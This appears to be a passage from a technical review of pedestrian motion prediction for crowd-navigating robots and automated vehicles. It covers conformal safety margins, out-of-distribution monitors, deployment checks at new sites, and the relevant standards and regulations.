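Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, instead changed the predictor and kept the same basic planner. Ten times a second, the planner compares ten straight paths, 36 degrees apart and one second long, and picks the one that best balances progress towards the goal against intrusion into people's personal space.

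They paired the planner with the constant velocity model and with two versions of Social GAN. One version made a single forecast. The other made 20, and the planner averaged its cost over all of them. Social GAN also forecasts the robot's own path as if the robot were a pedestrian. The planner tries to keep the robot close to that path, because the forecasts for everyone else are based on the robot following it.

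The first test was a simulation in which the robot and three people following ORCA crossed an area of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. Both versions of Social GAN, trained on the ETH recordings, had larger errors than both constant velocity models, one of which had added noise. The team suspects this is because ORCA often produces perfectly straight paths. But no predictor clearly did better than the others on the robot's closest distance to a person or its time to the goal.

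The researchers expected Social GAN to do better among real people. They ran 120 trials with a robot that balances on a ball, in a laboratory space of the same size.

| Condition | What people did | Trials per predictor | ADE, constant velocity | ADE, Social GAN, one forecast | ADE, Social GAN, 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Three people walked naturally between corners | 20 | 0.389 m | 0.357 m | 0.257 m |
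| Aggressive | One person walked straight on and left all the avoiding to the robot | 10 | 0.334 m | 0.393 m | 0.276 m |
| Distracted | One person crossed, then quickly turned back | 10 | 0.462 m | 0.504 m | 0.345 m |

They had set out three hypotheses in advance:

| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Social GAN is more accurate than constant velocity in every condition | True with 20 forecasts, but with one forecast only in the cooperative condition |
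| The robot navigates better with Social GAN in every condition | Rejected |
| Lower prediction error generally leads to better navigation | Rejected |

With 20 forecasts, the robot often kept farther from people in the cooperative and aggressive conditions, but no difference between predictors was statistically significant. Individual trials with lower prediction error tended to be safer and quicker, but the results were too scattered for the team to draw a conclusion.

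The scoring may explain part of the mismatch between accuracy and navigation. Poddar and colleagues score Social GAN by its closest forecast in their plots for recorded data and the simulation. If they did the same in the laboratory, the version with 20 forecasts had a best-of-20 advantage. The planner could not benefit from this because it had to average over all 20 without knowing which would be closest. When each predictor makes one forecast, constant velocity is more accurate in two of the three conditions. The planner may therefore never have received much better forecasts.

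The trials were also too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The team used a test based on how often a trial with one predictor had a better result than a trial with another. With ten trials per predictor, one must do better in at least 77 of the 100 possible pairings for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Participants said informally that the robot seemed safer, more predictable and more comfortable to be near when it used Social GAN. Distance and travel time may not capture these impressions.

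The result is most relevant to robots that plan over short distances. If someone walking at 1.3 m/s abruptly turns 20 degrees, the constant velocity model is only 45 cm off after one second, which is as far ahead as this planner's paths extend. A robot choosing between two corridors several seconds ahead could gain more from a better predictor.

### A safety margin from past errors

Instead of relying on better forecasts, a robot can keep far enough away to allow for their errors. Conformal prediction calculates the distance needed. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, explain the method and use it in a planner as follows:

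1. Run the predictor on movements whose outcome is known, and measure the $n$ errors at a given time ahead, such as two seconds.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, and take as the margin the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Keep the robot away from each predicted position by at least the robot's radius, the person's radius and the margin.

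With 99 errors and a 90% target, the margin is the 90th smallest error, because 100 × 0.9 is 90. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so it applies to the constant velocity model as well as to a network, though a less accurate predictor gets a wider margin.

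A high target needs a lot of data. With 99 errors, the margin for a 99% target is the largest error, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999 errors. The percentage is also an average over everyone, so if 8% of people stop suddenly, the margin could fail for all of them and still meet the 90% target.

A 90% margin at each time step does not cover 90% of whole paths, since a person can leave the margin at one step and return at the next. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* by measuring the largest error along each path, so that one margin covers the entire forecast.

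The guarantee assumes that the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning their order does not affect their joint probability. A new site can break this assumption. Suppose the margin is 60 cm, and 30% of the errors at the calibration site were larger than 30 cm. If people at the new site turn more often and every error doubles, the forecasts will miss by more than the margin 30% of the time instead of 10%.

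### Margins that adapt

Adaptive conformal prediction responds to such changes. Once the robot has seen where a person went, a program adjusts the allowed miss rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate in use, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $m_t$ is 1 if the person ended up outside the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the rate in use from 10% to 5.5%, and the margin widens from the 90th to the 95th smallest of 99 errors. Each forecast without a miss raises the rate by half a percentage point, so nine of them cancel one miss.

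Two misses in a row reduce the allowed miss rate to 1%, which makes the margin equal to the largest error on record. A third takes the rate below zero, and the margin becomes infinite. These infinite margins are how the method guarantees its average miss rate. It allows at most 12 misses in the first 100 forecasts, whatever people do, provided that it receives the result of each forecast before making the next. But no planner can keep a robot infinitely far from someone. A step size of 0.005 makes infinite margins rarer but raises the limit to 30 misses.

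The robot also has to wait two seconds to check a two-second forecast, so the margin widens only after someone has moved unexpectedly. Huang and colleagues object that a guarantee about the long-run average requires a long warm-up among people, which is impractical in a crowd.

In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested a planner with standard adaptive margins in a simulated area of 10 by 10 metres, where eight people walked in different directions. The margins repeatedly became infinite, and the robot reached its goal within the time limit in only 20% of runs. This is the freezing robot problem again, but here the safety margin causes it instead of the forecasts. With either of two other ways of updating the margin, the robot reached its goal in every run.

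The robot that froze also had the lowest collision rate, 10% against 20% for the other two. That difference is a single run if this experiment used ten runs per setting, as the main experiments did. The team counts a run as successful if the robot arrives in time, even if it comes too close to someone on the way, so the 100% success rates don't mean every run was safe.

Their complete system, CoCoNav, adjusts the margin according to both the latest miss and the accumulated excess of misses. Its planner treats the margin as a preference, so it can always produce a path, and a second program then checks that path against the margin. If the path fails, the program checks alternatives, such as slowing down or waiting. If none passes, the robot brakes and records that it had no verified action. Across three patterns of crowd movement and three densities, the robot reached its goal in at least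 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%.

CoCoNav's guarantee is weaker than its 90% target might suggest. The bound on how often the robot gets too close to someone adds three amounts to the allowed miss rate:

- the share of time steps at which the sensors missed a person
- the share at which the robot had no verified action
- an allowance that shrinks slowly as the robot runs

If the robot has no verified action 30% of the time, the bound is at least 40%. The allowance shrinks over time, but with the relevant tuning constant set to 1, it is still about 15 percentage points after an hour at ten updates a second.

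### When the plan changes the people

People who react to the robot also break the exchangeability assumption, even at a familiar site. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian and a self-driving car. Recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car don't show what they would do if the car accelerated. The car's plan depends on the margin, but the plan changes how people move, and their movement determines how large the margin should have been. Changing the margin changes the plan, so the same problem recurs.

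The researchers deal with this by limiting the effect of each change of plan. The planner starts with a margin wide enough to be safe, and the researchers collect new forecast errors while the robot follows that first plan. Before adopting a new plan, the planner calculates how far the change could shift anyone's path and adds that distance to the margin. For example, if the margin is 60 cm and the change could shift a person's path by 20 cm, the new margin is 80 cm.

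This gives a guarantee for each plan, but it requires knowing how strongly people can react. The method also assumes that a small change in the robot's movement causes only a proportionately small change in people's movement. This assumption can fail at a kerb or doorway, where a robot slowing slightly might prompt a waiting person to walk, shifting their path by metres.

Huang and colleagues instead simulate how people react to the robot. Their program plans a path, simulates people responding to it, measures the forecast errors in that simulation, adjusts the safety margin to match and plans again. It repeats this until the plan settles or it reaches a set number of rounds. The resulting margin is right for the simulated people, who follow ORCA, but real people may give way less readily. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a simulated walker that avoided nobody passed through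 an ORCA crowd more safely than walkers using ORCA, because everyone else got out of its way.

### Adaptive margins in a learned policy

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive margins to train a navigation policy, the network that chooses the robot's velocity. The policy learns by trial and error in a simulator, where the robot shares a 12-by-12-metre area with 20 simulated people who follow ORCA.

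Their program adjusts the margin directly rather than the allowed miss rate. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 10 cm, a miss widens the margin by 9 cm and a forecast within the margin narrows it by 1 cm, so a few misses can't make it infinite. The program runs several such estimates with different step sizes and favours those that have recently worked best.

The policy receives the predicted positions and their margins as input. Training also limits how far and how often the robot may enter the areas around people's current and predicted positions, and these areas grow with the margins. The limit applies on average during training, so it doesn't rule out a collision in any particular case.

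The team tested the policy in three conditions that differed from training. In the first, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. In the second, everyone followed the social force model instead of ORCA. In the third, people walked in close groups. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Policy | Training conditions | Some fast walkers | Social force pedestrians | Groups |
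|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margins | 7.3% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 28.9% |
| Margins as input only | 5.9% | 23.0% | 2.6% | 16.9% |
| Margins and intrusion limit, constant velocity forecasts | 3.7% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| Margins and intrusion limit, learned forecasts | 2.9% | 12.8% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

The last two rows are nearly the same, although one policy uses the constant velocity model and the other a network called the Gumbel social transformer. The choice of predictor made much less difference than how the policy used the prediction errors. The largest improvement came with the intrusion limit. But the comparison doesn't include a policy with that limit and a fixed margin, so we can't tell how much of the benefit depends on adaptive margins.

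Even the best policies collided in about one run in eight when some people walked fast, more than three times their rate in training conditions. The extra caution also increased the time to reach the goal in training conditions, from 12.9 seconds for the policy without margins to 17.5 for the policy with learned forecasts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of change can't represent everything a robot might meet. They also ran the policy on a real robot outdoors, but the collision rates come from simulation.

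### Crowds that do not make way

Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, tested a change that the main results of the 2025 comparison did not cover. They trained the same kind of policy, with adaptive margins, in crowds that either did or did not react to the robot, then tested each policy in the other kind of crowd. A run counted as successful if the robot reached its goal in time without a collision.

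| Policy and training crowd | Success when nobody reacts | Success when everyone reacts | Path length when everyone reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' policy, nobody reacts | 97.2% | 100% | 16.2 m |
| Yao and colleagues' policy, everyone reacts | 59.5% | 99.2% | 10.7 m |
| Yao and colleagues' policy, varied crowds | 91.9% | 99.5% | 13.9 m |
| RCRA, which adjusts to the people nearby | 95.5% | 99.3% | 11.0 m |

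The policy trained among people who make way for the robot collided in 40% of runs when nobody made way. Adaptive margins did not prevent this, even though the policy received them as input, because it had learned to take short paths that were safe only if people moved. A policy trained among people who ignored the robot was safe in both crowds, but when people were willing to make way, its paths were about 50% longer than the first policy's.

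A margin based only on the size of errors is also affected in the same way by helpful and dangerous surprises. If someone steps half a metre aside to let the robot through, the forecast that they would walk straight on is wrong by half a metre. The margin may then widen, and the planner would keep the robot further from that person even though they have made room for it.

The team's own method, RCRA (reactivity-conditioned residual adaptation), is designed to detect who is making way for the robot. It starts with the cautious policy and trains adjustments to it in a crowd that reacts to the robot. A separate network uses each nearby person's recent movement to estimate the probability that they will react. RCRA applies the adjustments more strongly when people seem likely to cooperate, giving most weight to those close to the robot and in front of it.

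RCRA's paths are nearly as short as the shortest when everyone reacts to the robot, but it is less safe than the cautious policy in all five kinds of crowd tested. When people switched between reacting to the robot and ignoring it during a run, RCRA collided in 5.5% of runs and the cautious policy in 1.1%. In crowds where nobody reacted, the network wrongly predicted cooperation 12.6% of the time. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, its average accuracy over the two kinds of behaviour was 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

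In trials on a real robot with simulated pedestrians, RCRA succeeded in all 30 of its runs, and the policy trained only among people who react succeeded in 23 of 30. But Santjoko and colleagues gave the robot advance information about which pedestrians would react, so the trials did not test whether it could identify them without help. At a site where nobody has yet recorded how people respond to the robot, the cautious policy is safer to start with, though its trips take longer.

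## Deciding whether a predictor may run at a new site

Before a car or robot runs at a new site, its operator must decide whether the predictor is good enough for that place. The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, separates this decision from approval of the vehicle itself. Type approval assesses the automated vehicle, and deployment approval assesses its safety in the environment where it will operate. Monitoring and any changes come later.

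The same separation suits a trajectory predictor, because good results elsewhere are only indirect evidence of how it will perform at the new site. An operator could use the seven steps below to decide whether to run it there, though no standard prescribes them.

| Step | Go on if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the site and its people | The description covers every street, hour and type of weather in which the machine will run | Finish the survey, or plan for a smaller area or fewer hours |
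| 2. List the behaviours the machine must tolerate | The machine avoids harm in a staged or simulated version of each | Change the planner or lower the speed |
| 3. Record local motion while the predictor runs without control | There are enough encounters, with few or no failures | Keep recording, or fix the failures and start the count again |
| 4. Compare the predictor with a tuned constant velocity model | It gives more timely warnings without many more false alarms | Use the simpler model if it passes step 3, or retrain |
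| 5. Set limits on speed and area | The machine can stop in time even when a forecast is as late as the worst one recorded | Lower the limit or leave out the street |
| 6. Release with monitoring | Errors and warnings stay within the range seen in step 3 | Go to step 7 |
| 7. Restrict or withdraw | The operator has found the cause, and the corrected version passes from step 3 onwards | Keep the restriction |

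### The site and the behaviour to allow for

The description should cover anything that could differ from the training data, including the layout, the traffic rules, the mix of road users and how crowded the site gets. Scene embeddings can give an early estimate of how hard the transfer will be, but the operator also has to list what people there might do.

Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How many operational design domains, objects, and events?*, give examples of pedestrian behavior that are a starting point for deciding whether a predictor may run at a new site. The examples include ordinary crossings, common rule-breaking such as crossing mid-block or walking while distracted, defiant jaywalking, and attacks on the vehicle. They also cover people who can't follow rules, such as children and impaired adults.

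The machine can tolerate a behaviour without predicting it. A car that passes a school gate slowly enough can stop for a child who runs out, even if its predictor gave that a probability near zero. Listing the behaviours that the machine must tolerate also lets reviewers check for omissions. Uber's software did not assign a goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and someone comparing it with such a list could have noticed this before the crash in Tempe.

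### Running the predictor without control

In step 3, the new predictor runs in shadow mode, making forecasts that don't affect the machine's movement while a human driver or an existing program controls it. Once the period covered by a forecast ends, a program compares the forecast with where the person went. The operator should also run the planner in shadow mode and count how often it would have braked too late or for no reason, because displacement error is a poor guide to either.

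The operator can tune both predictors on the first part of the recordings and test them on the rest. Local tuning is fair here, unlike in a transfer study, because the operator only needs to know which predictor works better at this site.

For the comparison in step 4, the most informative people are those for whom only one predictor gave a timely warning. Suppose the network warned in time for 14 of 18 such people and the constant velocity model for the other 4. If the two predictors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24% of the time, so a 12 to 6 result would be weak evidence that the network is better. False alarms need the same comparison.

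Like any open-loop test, shadow mode can't show how people would respond to the new system's own movements, so the operator also needs a low-speed trial with the predictor in control and a trained person ready to stop the machine. The Tempe crash shows that such a person may not be watching, so the speed should be low enough to limit the harm if they aren't.

### How many encounters are enough

The operator first has to define a failure, for example a case in which the planner would have braked too late for someone stepping into the road. If failures occur with probability $p$ and encounters are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

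$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the operator needs about 4,740 encounters in total to show the same thing.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because a robot that meets 500 people a day would fail every two days on average. That might be acceptable if the failure is a late forecast that the speed limit makes harmless, but not if it is a collision. Showing that the collision rate is below one in a million would take 3 million encounters, or more than 16 years for that robot. Counting collisions before release is therefore impractical, and the operator has to rely on warning signs that occur more often than collisions and on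 limits that reduce the harm.

The bound is also too optimistic when encounters depend on one another. Suppose the 3,000 encounters come from 100 commuters who each pass 30 times. If each commuter always behaves in the same way, the recordings contain only 100 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 3% instead of 0.1%. A rough correction for $m$ encounters per person is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

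where $\rho$ is the correlation between encounters with the same person. Even with a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 encounters are worth only about 440, and the bound is about 0.7%. Friends who walk together and passengers leaving the same bus reduce the number of independent cases in the same way.

Recordings from the site may contain too few examples of rare behaviour to test the predictor on it. If 1% of pedestrians step into the road away from a crossing, 3,000 encounters include about 30 of them. Even if the predictor fails on none of those 30, its failure rate for such people could still be as high as about 10%. A behaviour that occurs once in 5,000 encounters has a 55% chance of not appearing in the 3,000 recorded. The operator can stage such cases with actors or dummies, but staged crossings don't show how often the behaviour occurs at the site or how varied it is.

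Repeated attempts weaken the result further. A predictor that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-encounter test by luck. If its developers test it five times, making changes in between that don't alter its failure rate, the chance of at least one pass is 23%. The operator should record every attempt and restart the count after any software update that could affect the forecasts, such as the update behind Cruise's collision with a bus.

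### Limits on speed and area

The recordings show how late a forecast can be, and the speed limit should allow for this. The car in the earlier braking example, with its 0.3-second delay and braking of 6 m/s², needs 13.6 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If its forecasts of people stepping out can be half a second late, it must drive at no more than 32 km/h to stop within the same distance.

A stricter limit would make it unnecessary to forecast whether someone will step out. Suppose a pedestrian stands at a distance $d$ from the car's lane and could set off at speed $w$. If the car is far away, it can stop. If it is very close, it passes before the pedestrian reaches the lane. At higher speeds there is a range of distances between these two at which the car can do neither. This range disappears if the car's speed satisfies

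$$v \le 2a\left(\frac{d}{w} - \tau\right)$$

where $a$ is its deceleration and $\tau$ is its response delay. For the same car and a walking speed of 1.3 m/s, the limits are as follows:

| Pedestrian's distance from the lane | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 4 km/h |
| 1 m | 20 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 37 km/h |
| 2 m | 54 km/h |

The calculation leaves out people who run or who walk into the side of the car as it passes. Even so, it would make a car crawl past everyone standing close to the kerb. A working group of the engineering association IEEE raises the same difficulty in *Overview of P2846* (2022), asking whether a driver should expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only what experience suggests is reasonably foreseeable.

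The safe speed may differ between a bus stop and a playground, so a single speed limit for the whole site will usually be too low or too high. The operator can also exclude a narrow street with a crowded pavement, or use it only at quiet hours. Conformal margins fitted to the local recordings can help set a robot's distance from people.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions while the machine runs

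Conditions can change after release, for example when a school term starts or roadworks close a pavement. One monitor for step 6 uses the forecast errors, which the machine can measure a few seconds after each forecast. A program keeps a running total $S$ of the amount by which each error $e_t$ exceeds an allowance $k$, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

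Suppose the ADE averaged 0.4 metres in step 3 and the operator sets $k$ to 0.5 metres. While errors stay near 0.4, the total keeps returning to zero. If the average rises to 0.7 metres, the total grows by about 0.2 metres per person and reaches an alarm level of 5 metres after about 25 people.

This monitor warns only after forecasts have been wrong. Other monitors check whether the inputs resemble the training data, so they can warn before anyone knows the outcome. One method trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and measures how much their forecasts differ. Large differences suggest that the training data didn't determine the forecast.

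A network converts each scene into a list of numbers. Density methods fit a probability distribution to the lists from the training scenes and flag a new scene if its list falls where the distribution has low density. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) uses a mixture of normal distributions.

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, add a test that the machine can carry out on motion it has already observed:

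1. The program splits a road user's recent positions into an earlier and a later half.
2. The predictor's encoder, whose parameters stay fixed, processes the earlier half.
3. An extra decoder forecasts the later half, and the program compares the forecast with what happened.
4. The program calculates how sensitive the resulting loss $L_{past}$ is to the numbers $h$ that enter the decoder's last layer.

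The score is the size of this gradient:

$$\text{score} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_{past}}{\partial h} \right\rVert_2$$

The main predictor's forecasts don't change, and the check took about 3 to 4 milliseconds per step in the team's simulator.

The team tested the method on Shifts, a large set of driving recordings. Its test data include two cities missing from the training data, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow. The usual measure for such detectors is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

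| Detection method | AUROC on Shifts |
|---|---|
| Single networks, two designs | 51.8% and 52.8% |
| Ensembles of five, same designs | 50.9% and 52.1% |
| Density in the feature space | 56.8% |
| Gradient | 71.0% |

The gradient method is clearly the best of these, but it is unreliable for a single scene. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar scenes would flag only 19% of unfamiliar ones. The method would work better for judging a whole site. In 200 independent scenes, the operator would expect about 10 flags under familiar conditions and 39 under unfamiliar ones, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

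An unfamiliar scene also isn't necessarily forecast badly. When De Vita and colleagues used the loss itself as the score, the AUROC was only 51%, so the extra decoder forecast familiar and unfamiliar scenes about equally well. They don't report how well the gradient identifies the main predictor's largest errors, which an operator would most want to know.

On Argoverse, the team removed left turns, right turns or fast vehicles from the training data and then tried to detect them. The gradient method had an AUROC of 70% to 79%, but the missing kinds of movement often had lower scores than the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on Shifts. Results also varied more between training runs. The team blames unstable training, but whatever the cause, an operator without examples of unfamiliar scenes can't know whether a high or a low score should raise the alarm.

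The best results came from a driving simulator, where the team used the score to detect collisions one second in advance. The AUROC was 96% at both intersections and roundabouts, compared with 68% and 91% for the best alternative. Even with a perfect warning one second ahead, a car travelling at 40 km/h would still hit a stationary object at about 20 km/h, assuming the delay and braking used above. All three tests involved vehicles, so they don't show how well the method would work for pedestrians.

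An operator needs to monitor both the predictor's inputs and its forecast errors. Only forecast errors can reveal when people approach in a familiar way but then behave differently than before, but an error monitor may react too late to a single strange object.

### What to fall back to

A system can respond to a warning by switching to a handcrafted predictor, using either a fixed threshold or a learned routing function to decide when. The handcrafted predictor can also be wrong, for example when someone starts walking from the kerb or when roadworks have made the map out of date.

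The operator should therefore test the fallback on the scenes that trigger it. A constant velocity model with an average error of 0.4 metres across all recordings might have an average error of 1.5 metres in the flagged scenes, because people turn and stop more often there. In that case, switching to it would offer little protection.

Slowing down helps no matter which predictor is wrong. From 20 km/h, the car in the earlier examples stops within 4.2 metres, less than a third of the distance it needs from 40 km/h. It can then use the handcrafted forecast with wider margins, and it has more time to correct a mistake.

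Stopping is not always safe. A car that brakes hard can cause a rear-end collision, and a delivery robot that stops halfway across a road is in more danger than one that finishes crossing. A robot that stops in a doorway can block an exit. A single snow shower can also make a whole fleet stop across a city at once. The fallback should include a place to stop, such as the kerbside or the edge of a corridor, and a way to reach it slowly.

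The response should also match the evidence:

| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| One unfamiliar scene | Slow down and use the tested fallback until the scene has passed |
| More flagged scenes or larger errors over many encounters | Restrict the speed, area or hours of every machine at the site |
| A near miss caused by a forecast, or a sustained alarm that nobody can explain | Withdraw the predictor from the site and investigate |

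### What the standards ask

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) is the most relevant standard for wrong forecasts by road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by a function's poor specification or inadequate performance rather than by component failure. A predictor that runs as programmed but forecasts the wrong path fits this description.

The introduction to the standard mentions machine learning. The standard's clauses cover conditions that can make planning algorithms unsafe, restrictions on the vehicle's functions, the risk from unknown scenarios, and the decision to release. ISO also added a clause on activities after release, which matches steps 6 and 7. Developers following the standard specify acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. The standard applies to series-production road vehicles, so it does not cover pavement robots. The 2022 edition is current,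 but a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

UL 4600 uses a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. By that definition, a safety case for Phoenix doesn't cover Boston unless the company extends both the argument and the evidence. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision, so a developer can't rely on a safety driver to correct a wrong forecast.

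IEEE 2846 is the standard closest to the list of behaviours in step 2. It sets out minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider in safety-related models (IEEE, 2022). IEEE has since approved an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025. IEEE's working group places prediction and perception errors outside the standard's scope, so following it is not evidence that a predictor is accurate. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and checking values for the assumptions. Local recordings could supply some of those values, such as how fast people at the site set off from the kerb.

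For robots, the published scope of ISO 13482 doesn't mention forecasts of human movement. The first edition (ISO, 2014) covers the safe design of personal care robots, including mobile servant robots and robots that carry people. A second edition, which was in its approval phase in June 2026, extends to service robots in commercial use and, according to ISO, considers the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. Limits on contact can reduce the harm from a wrong forecast, but they don't show how often the robot will make wrong forecasts.

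### Whether regulators require local evidence

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must have their safety management audited, provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real-world trials, and monitor the system continuously after release.

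The rules don't set a maximum forecast error. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft relied on a safety case instead of one fixed performance measure. The announced requirements also don't include a separate test of the predictor in each new city, although a manufacturer could put such a test in its safety case.

The rules may even make it easier to move a vehicle without new local evidence. The UN forum added them to two international agreements, from 1958 and 1998. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one participating country can be sold in the others without further controls, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Japan and Germany both belong to it, but traffic keeps left in Japan and right in Germany, a difference that could affect a learned predictor. The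 United States, Canada and China adopted the rules under the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for this mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. National and city authorities may add their own conditions for operating a service.

After the Tempe crash, NTSB (2019) asked for more scrutiny before road tests. It recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments from developers and judge whether their safeguards were adequate. It also urged Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and operator inattention, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. These recommendations cover the whole test programme and include no requirement for evidence about forecasts.

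A draft ISO standard for earth-moving machinery is more explicit about relocation. ISO says the standard's processes will apply again when a company adapts an existing system to a new operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is supposed to work). The draft doesn't cover cars or pavement robots, but their operators could adopt the same rule and return to step 1 whenever the streets, the people or the permitted conditions change.
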